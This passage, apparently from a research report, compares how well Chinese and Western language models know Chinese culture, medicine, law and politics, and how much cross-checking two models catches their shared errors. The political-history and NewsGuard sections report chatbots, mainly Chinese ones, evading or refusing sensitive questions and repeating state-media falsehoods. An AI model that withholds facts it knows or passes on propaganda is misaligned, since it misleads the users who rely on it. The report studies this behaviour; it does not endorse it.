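Web search can make up for many such gaps. In tests by He and colleagues, letting models search cut the difference between GPT-4o and a very small Qwen model from 42.4 points to 9.3. Someone who needs a fact from the open web may therefore gain more from searching than from asking a second model.

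### Culture and everyday Chinese

Chinese models still led American ones on traditional culture in late 2025. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, gave six Chinese and four American models 629 questions with web search turned off. The Chinese models were ahead by 6.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions. There were only 29 short-answer questions, so the last gap is fewer than five answers per model.

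The American models did worst on literary classics, poetry and famous people, and were nearly level with the Chinese models on history and opera. When asked for three poems about the winter solstice, GPT-5.1 included one about a different festival.

Results on everyday speech are more mixed. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 questions about expressions from five Chinese-speaking places. In Malaysia and Singapore, for example, a café customer who asks for a "kick ball" (踢球) wants Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A model had to select every correct interpretation and no wrong one. The table shows the strongest model from each group.

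| Place | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 78.8% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Taiwan | 81.9% | 77.6% | 83.4% |
| Hong Kong | 80.8% | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| Malaysia | 73.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Singapore | 42.7% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

Only the Hong Kong and Singapore gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce. DeepSeek and Qwen both beat GPT-5.1 on Hong Kong expressions, many of them in Cantonese, and DeepSeek scored nearly as well as people. But the other three Chinese models did worse than GPT-5.1, so this isn't a strength of Chinese models in general. The other Western models were small, so GPT-5.1 is the only fair test of a leading Western model's knowledge.

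Some of these errors occur because the models fail to use knowledge they have. When Zheng and colleagues told five of the models to answer as a regional expert, accuracy rose in 20 of 25 combinations of model and place. GPT-5.1 did much better on Hong Kong when they had it work through the regional clues step by step. A user could therefore close part of the gap without changing models.

These are the best available results on popular culture, since many of the expressions come from slang, food and shopping. Models did worse on these everyday subjects than on law or healthcare. Local geography is harder to judge because Chinese SimpleQA's main results combine its 99 narrow subjects into six broad ones, none of which is geography.

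### Traditional medicine

Chinese models might be expected to have an advantage in traditional Chinese medicine, which has its own theory of disease, herbal prescriptions and licensing exams. In *LingLanMedBench*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.5% on the licensing exam, compared with 87.6% for GPT-5. The gap was wider on the 400 hardest questions, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 81.0% and GPT-5 scored 52.3%.

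Those exam questions date from 2000 to 2016 and were already public. The team's other questions had not appeared online, and the two models were almost level on the single-choice ones about basic theory (86.1% and 85.4%) and the ones about choosing the right prescription for a patient (90.0% and 90.6%). Chinese models may therefore owe part of their exam lead to having seen the questions in training. They probably also know more, because DeepSeek was still 6 points ahead on packaged Chinese medicines and about 15 points ahead at extracting information from classical medical texts.

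The gap is much wider among small models that people can run on their own computers. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 of them on 38,279 licensing questions. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 60.8%, while Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion, scored 39.6%. A newer Gemma 4 model scored 44.7%, still below a much smaller Qwen3.5 model. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that Qwen's developers trained it on far more Chinese text.

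Memorization could have raised scores here too. Three licensed practitioners independently answered each of 4,801 questions, and on 616 of them all three were wrong. The model with the highest overall score got 87.3% on those 616, slightly above its average, as one would expect if its training data had included many of the answers.

In practice, large models from both countries seem about equally good at traditional Chinese medicine. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, gave 16 models 60 real outpatient cases. Five senior specialists scored the reports on a five-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. On average, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 points higher than practicing physicians, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 each scored 0.63 points higher. Three models built specifically for Chinese medicine scored lower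 than the physicians.

### Law and office work

The best recent test suggests that Chinese law does not favor Chinese models. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients and write a legal memo, using 264 Chinese and 197 American court cases. Each client described events from their own point of view and left things out, so the model had to ask the right questions.

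On the Chinese cases, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.50, slightly behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. All the judges were American models, though none judged a model from its own company. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model scored below GPT-5.5, so the ranking is unlikely to reflect a bias towards their employer.

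The test mostly measures skill at questioning and reasoning, so a Chinese model could still recall more local statutes. But the test does show that a good general model can overcome whatever disadvantage it has with Chinese legal text.

DeepSeek reports the opposite result for office work. On 30 Chinese professional tasks, human judges rated its V4 Pro at least equal to Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. The company credits this partly to V4's use of formal Chinese conventions, such as the standard way of numbering headings. This is a plausible advantage for a Chinese developer, but DeepSeek chose the tasks, so they may favor its model.

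### Did American models learn Chinese from spam?

Before training a model, its developer builds a vocabulary of tokens (words and word fragments). The usual method starts from tiny pieces and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. A long phrase gets its own token only if it is very common in the sample, so a public vocabulary offers clues about text the developer keeps secret.

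In 2024, people who examined GPT-4o's vocabulary found that more than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam websites, such as "Beijing race car betting". These 100 tokens are a tiny and unusual part of the vocabulary, so Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* was wrong to infer that such phrases made up 90% of the training language.

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had experts label the roughly 1,600 Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that are longer than two characters. The share related to pornography or gambling was more than 40% in one version of the study and more than 23% in another. Junk of all kinds made up about 1% of such tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, 0.2% in DeepSeek's and 0.1% in that of Google's Gemma. The problem is therefore specific to OpenAI rather than common to Western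 models.

The team also estimated how much spam GPT-4o had trained on. A word's frequency tends to be inversely proportional to its rank, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates how often it appeared. From this they estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining text.

The estimate is uncertain because, as *Problematic Tokens* (2024) notes, developers build the vocabulary separately from the text they train the model on. It is also in doubt because GPT-4o could repeat only 54% of the junk tokens, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. A model that had read a phrase thousands of times should be able to repeat it, so OpenAI may have removed much of the spam before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think the phrases were in the pretraining text but missing from later training.

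OpenAI kept the same vocabulary for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to the study, which ends in August 2025 and so doesn't cover GPT-6. A company can reuse a vocabulary without training on the same spam again. GPT-5's 87.6% on the Chinese medicine exam and GPT-5.1's 81.0% on mainland expressions suggest that any lasting damage to the models' knowledge of China is small.

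### Restricted history

Western models have their clearest advantage on a few politically sensitive events. Pan and Xu found a 36-point gap in refusals between DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Pierson and Wang report that DeepSeek's chatbot also evaded questions about Xi Jinping and the "zero COVID" policy.

This advantage doesn't extend to Chinese history in general, where Liu, Zhao and colleagues found almost no gap. Since Chinese models seem to know most of the well-known facts but withhold them, the advantage could shrink quickly if their developers changed post-training. There is little sign of that, because a newer model that repeats the government's account instead of refusing is no better as a source.

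### Subjects on which both are weak

Consulting both a Chinese and a Western model doesn't help when both lack the same knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, reports that models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on important cultural events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Both groups are also weak in smaller languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur.

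Chinese and Western models can get the same question wrong, even on well-documented subjects. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' test, all four American models and three of the six Chinese ones incorrectly answered a question about the Four Great Tragedies of the Yuan dynasty, a group of classic plays.

Web search helps little with local events that left almost no text, or with what people write inside closed apps. For some of these subjects, a person with local knowledge is a better second source than another model. People answered 79.5% of the Singapore questions correctly, about 22 percentage points more than the best model. A model's confidence may also fail to reveal these gaps, since the one model that Zheng and colleagues examined for confidence was often highly confident in its wrong answers about Singapore.

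## How many errors would cross-checking catch?

In the most direct test so far, comparing two models' verdicts exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes, and pairing models from different families barely helped. No known study has isolated the effect of a model's country of origin. A Chinese-Western pair should do better on subjects where one model is censored or poorly informed, but mostly by exposing that model's mistakes rather than the better-informed model's.

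### The formula

Suppose a user asks two models whether a claim is true and trusts the answer if they agree. The danger is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens:

false agreement = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1))√(p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. Their product is how often both would accept the same false claim if their errors were unrelated. The correlation, ρ, is 0 in that case and 1 if the errors always coincide. The two square roots measure how much each model's verdicts vary from claim to claim. If either model is always right or always wrong, its verdicts don't vary and the second term is zero.

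The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two models. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both will accept 1% of them by coincidence (0.1 × 0.1). The square roots multiply to 0.09, so a correlation of 0.26 adds 2.3 percentage points and a correlation of 0.36 adds 3.2.

| Correlation | False claims both models accept | Share of one model's mistakes the other catches |
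|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

For two models with the same error rate p, the share of errors caught is (1 − p)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so ρ tends to rise as p falls. Suppose p falls from 10% to 5% while ρ rises from 0.26 to 0.46. The user is safer overall because false agreement falls from 3.3% to 2.4%, but each model now catches only 51% of the other's mistakes instead of 67%.

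### When the checker is much worse

Now suppose the claims flatter the Chinese government, and a Western model accepts 5% of the false ones while a Chinese model accepts 60%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 3% of the false claims (0.05 × 0.60). That is 60% of the Western model's mistakes, so the Chinese model catches only 40% of them. When errors are independent, a checker misses a share of mistakes equal to its own error rate.

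The check works much better the other way round. The Western model would catch 95% of the Chinese model's mistakes.

A low correlation can be misleading when two models have such different error rates. The Western model accepts only 5% of the false claims, so the share that both models accept can't exceed 5%. It reaches that limit at a correlation of just 0.19. At that point the Chinese model catches none of the Western model's mistakes, though someone might take 0.19 as a sign that the two models' errors are independent.

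An error rate of 60% is high but not absurd. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) found that five Chinese chatbots failed that often on false claims promoted by Beijing. However, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, counts refusals as failures, according to *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), and a model that refuses to answer hasn't accepted the claim.

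### What happens with real models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets of claims about subjects such as geography, arithmetic and film reviews. They trained two kinds of simple classifier to read most of the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The mass-mean classifier compares a claim with the average true claim and the average false one, while the logistic classifier learns a boundary between true and false claims.

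On average, both models accepted about 9% of the false claims. Disagreement exposed 43% of the better model's mistakes with the mass-mean classifier and 39% with the logistic one. A chatbot user, who sees only written answers, would probably do worse. When the test used written yes-or-no answers instead, and adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, both models accepted 13% to 15% of the false claims.

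Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation. With the mass-mean classifier, it fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the logistic classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). About half of false agreement comes from coincidence, which a lower correlation doesn't reduce. Gorbett and colleagues found that false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they belong to the same family.

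Alibaba's Qwen is the only Chinese family in the study and supplies five of the 15 models. Of the 82 possible pairs from different families, 50 join a Qwen model with a Western one. The average across families is therefore largely a Chinese-Western average, and it makes a large general benefit from pairing Chinese and Western models unlikely. It can't separate the effect of country from that of company, and few of the claims concerned China.

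Other studies have also found only modest differences between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on a mix of easier tests and on one harder test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns below apply the formula to models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

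| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Caught, same family | Caught, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 58% | 67% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 52% | 59% |
| Chen, easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 | 42% | 49% |
| Chen, harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 | 54% | 56% |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 51% | 55% |

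The percentages for Chen and Kohli are minimums because their questions have more than one wrong answer, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert the user. Kim and colleagues found that on a leaderboard of 349 open-weight models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. This result and the 60% from their four-option leaderboard suggest that comparing two models' answers would reveal roughly half of the cases in which both are wrong.

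Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the American company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection.

### Would more models help?

Adding models soon stops helping. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

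independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

By this formula, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using just one judge from each family reduced the number of independent votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

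Some of those errors are debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about the items that every judge got wrong. But Kohli found almost the same number of independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

Chen measured how often all available models are wrong on the same problem. All 67 models in a larger group failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The group included DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as well as the leading American models. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

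That result is fairly encouraging. The best single model got about 16% of the problems wrong, so at least one other model had the right answer for roughly two thirds of its mistakes, though it is difficult to know which model was right.

The format of a question also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, partly because some models will guess correctly. When he asked 79 questions from the same test without the options, all the models failed on the same 10. People usually ask chatbots questions without listing options, so multiple-choice tests probably make the models look more complementary than they are.

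### Chinese-Western pairs

To isolate the effect of national origin, researchers would need to compare Chinese-Western pairs of models with pairs from different companies in the same country, matched for accuracy and size. Kim and colleagues' published data would be a good place to start. Their main analysis accounts for company and accuracy but not country. For now there are only scattered results for particular models, and they don't show a general advantage to pairing Chinese models with Western ones.

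In Kohli's panel, DeepSeek-V3 and the French model Mistral Large 3 had the third-highest correlation of the 36 pairs, at 0.56. The lowest, 0.16, was between two American models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Removing DeepSeek from the panel slightly increased the number of independent votes, while removing Qwen, which is also Chinese, reduced it.

*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 among DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.94 between the American models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If two models each have a 10% error rate, a correlation of 0.92 means that one would catch only about 7% of the other's mistakes. These correlations look too high to generalize from, since Qwen 2.5 7B is a small model from 2024 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is a flagship from 2026. They may be high partly because the test's builders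 dropped every question that three other models all answered correctly, which they acknowledge distorted the correlations among those three.

The best sign that Chinese and Western models make different errors comes from Chinese internet slang. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose the English equivalent of a slang expression. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often picked a phrase that people use in similar situations but that has a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max more often picked literal translations. If a Chinese and a Western model both get an expression wrong, they may therefore choose different answers, and the disagreement would alert the user. However, the results are totals for each model, so they don't show how often the models get the *same* expression wrong.

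Models that give different opinions don't necessarily catch each other's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by meaning and by how much structure the texts share, which it measures by compressing pairs of answers together. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the effect was modest. After the researchers accounted for structure, differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors.

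### Whom to believe when they disagree

If two models disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Chen tested four programs that try to pick the best model for each question. The most successful raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, which could easily be chance. Another gave GPT-5-mini a description of every model's strengths, and it picked the same top model every time. For general questions, a user should probably look up the answer when two models disagree or, if they can't, rely on the model with the better record.

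Asking the same model repeatedly won't reliably catch errors either. Ding (2026) analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). Even when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Cross-checking is easier for Chinese politics in one respect, because the user knows which way a Chinese model is likely to be biased. If it rejects a claim that flatters the government, that is much stronger evidence than if it accepts one. The table extends the earlier example, in which the Western model accepts 5% of false pro-government claims and the Chinese model accepts 60%. It assumes that half of pro-government claims are true, that each model accepts 95% of the true ones, and that the models' errors are independent.

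| Western model | Chinese model | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 97% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 70% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 8% |
| Rejects | Rejects | under 1% |

If only the Western model had accepted the claim, the chance that it is true would be 95%. The Chinese model's agreement raises that by only 2 points, to 97%, and would add nothing if the Chinese model accepted every false claim that the Western one did. A rejection from the Chinese model has a larger effect, lowering the chance from 95% to 70%, which is a good reason to check the claim elsewhere.

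### When both repeat the same Chinese source

Those calculations assume that the models err independently, which is least likely when both have learned from or searched the same Chinese text. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots in July on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. One claim was that eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te.

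When asked in Mandarin about the petition, Mistral's chatbot confirmed it and cited Xinhua. DeepSeek also confirmed it, citing the Chinese-language site of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, which French investigators say is run by Chinese state media employees. A careful user could have checked chatbots from three countries, found three different sources and still believed the false story.

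Overall, the chatbots repeated false claims in 24% of their answers to ordinary questions in English and 33% in Mandarin. DeepSeek's rates were 30% and 50%. If its errors were independent of the others', it would miss 30% of their false answers in English and 50% in Mandarin. These rates are rough because each chatbot gave only 20 such answers in each language. The chatbots also searched the web, so the audit doesn't show how they would have answered from their training text alone.

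Asking in English generally helps, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. On claims about Taiwan, the chatbots repeated falsehoods 33% of the time in English, not much below the 38% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest this is because the international press reports little local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media dominate the sources that chatbots find.

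Repeating a question in another language may catch even fewer errors with a Chinese model. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts, gave answers in English, French and Japanese that were almost identical to those in Mandarin. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o passed all ten in English but only eight in Chinese. Checking GPT-4o's answers against Qwen's could not have caught either failure, because Qwen failed every question.

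*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an August audit by the same NewsGuard researchers, tested seven Chinese chatbots and ten Western ones on pro-China false claims. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time and the Western ones 24% of the time. The trade publication Mediaweek gives refusal rates of 24% for the Chinese chatbots and 0.5% for the Western ones. Subtracting the refusals leaves rates of about 29% and 23.5% for repeating false claims, so refusals explain most of the gap.

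If errors were independent, a Chinese chatbot would correct about 47% of a Western chatbot's false answers, refuse to answer in 24% of cases and repeat the falsehood in 29%. A second Western chatbot would correct about 76%. Two Western chatbots may well make more similar errors, but the second would still be the better checker unless the correlation between their errors reached nearly 0.4. Some correlations across model families are that high, so the choice is closer than it would be if errors were independent. The Chinese chatbot's 47% is probably too high as well, because the petition story shows that Chinese and Western chatbots can share a falsehood.

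A user who gets a refusal at least knows that no check has taken place. But refusals aren't a reliable sign of Chinese censorship. In *Model Audit*, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the political prompts, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 22.5%.

### When to use a Chinese-Western pair

Pairing a Chinese model with a Western one is most useful when the user knows in advance which is likely to be weaker and uses the other to check it.

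| Subject | Best use of a second model |
|---|---|
| Claims that favor the Chinese government | A Western model, asked in English, to check a Chinese one |
| Traditional Chinese culture and Hong Kong expressions | A strong Chinese model to check a Western one |
| DeepSeek's code for projects that mention Tibet or Uyghurs | A Western model to review the code |
| Mathematics, law and general facts | The pair with the fewest shared errors on similar questions, whatever their countries |
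| Claims that make the Chinese government look bad | Possibly a Chinese model to check a Western one |

The last use is speculative, because NewsGuard tested only false claims that favor China. English-language websites also carry false stories that make China look bad, and a Western model may have learned some of them. A Chinese model's bias toward China would make it more likely to reject those stories, so the two models might make errors on different claims, which is the best case for cross-checking. But the same bias would also lead the Chinese model to reject true accounts of abuses, so the user would have to investigate many false alarms.

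A general tendency to answer "False" causes the same problem. *SWORD* found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo became much worse at rejecting false statements in Asian languages, while Qwen3 leaned towards answering "False". Qwen3 might therefore catch many of the other two models' mistakes in those languages, but partly because it tends to reject statements whether or not they are true. A checker that rejected every statement would never accept a false one, but it would be useless because its answers wouldn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

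Users can detect some false agreement without a third model by also asking about the opposite claim. If two models both answer yes when asked whether 61 is larger than 72, and yes again when asked whether it is smaller, they certainly share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this method revealed between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, with written answers and after adjusting for the tendency to say yes. The method works only when the models contradict themselves. Two chatbots that had both learned the petition story from state media could consistently answer yes when asked whether the petition existed and no when asked whether it was nonexistent, and the user would need another source to discover the error.
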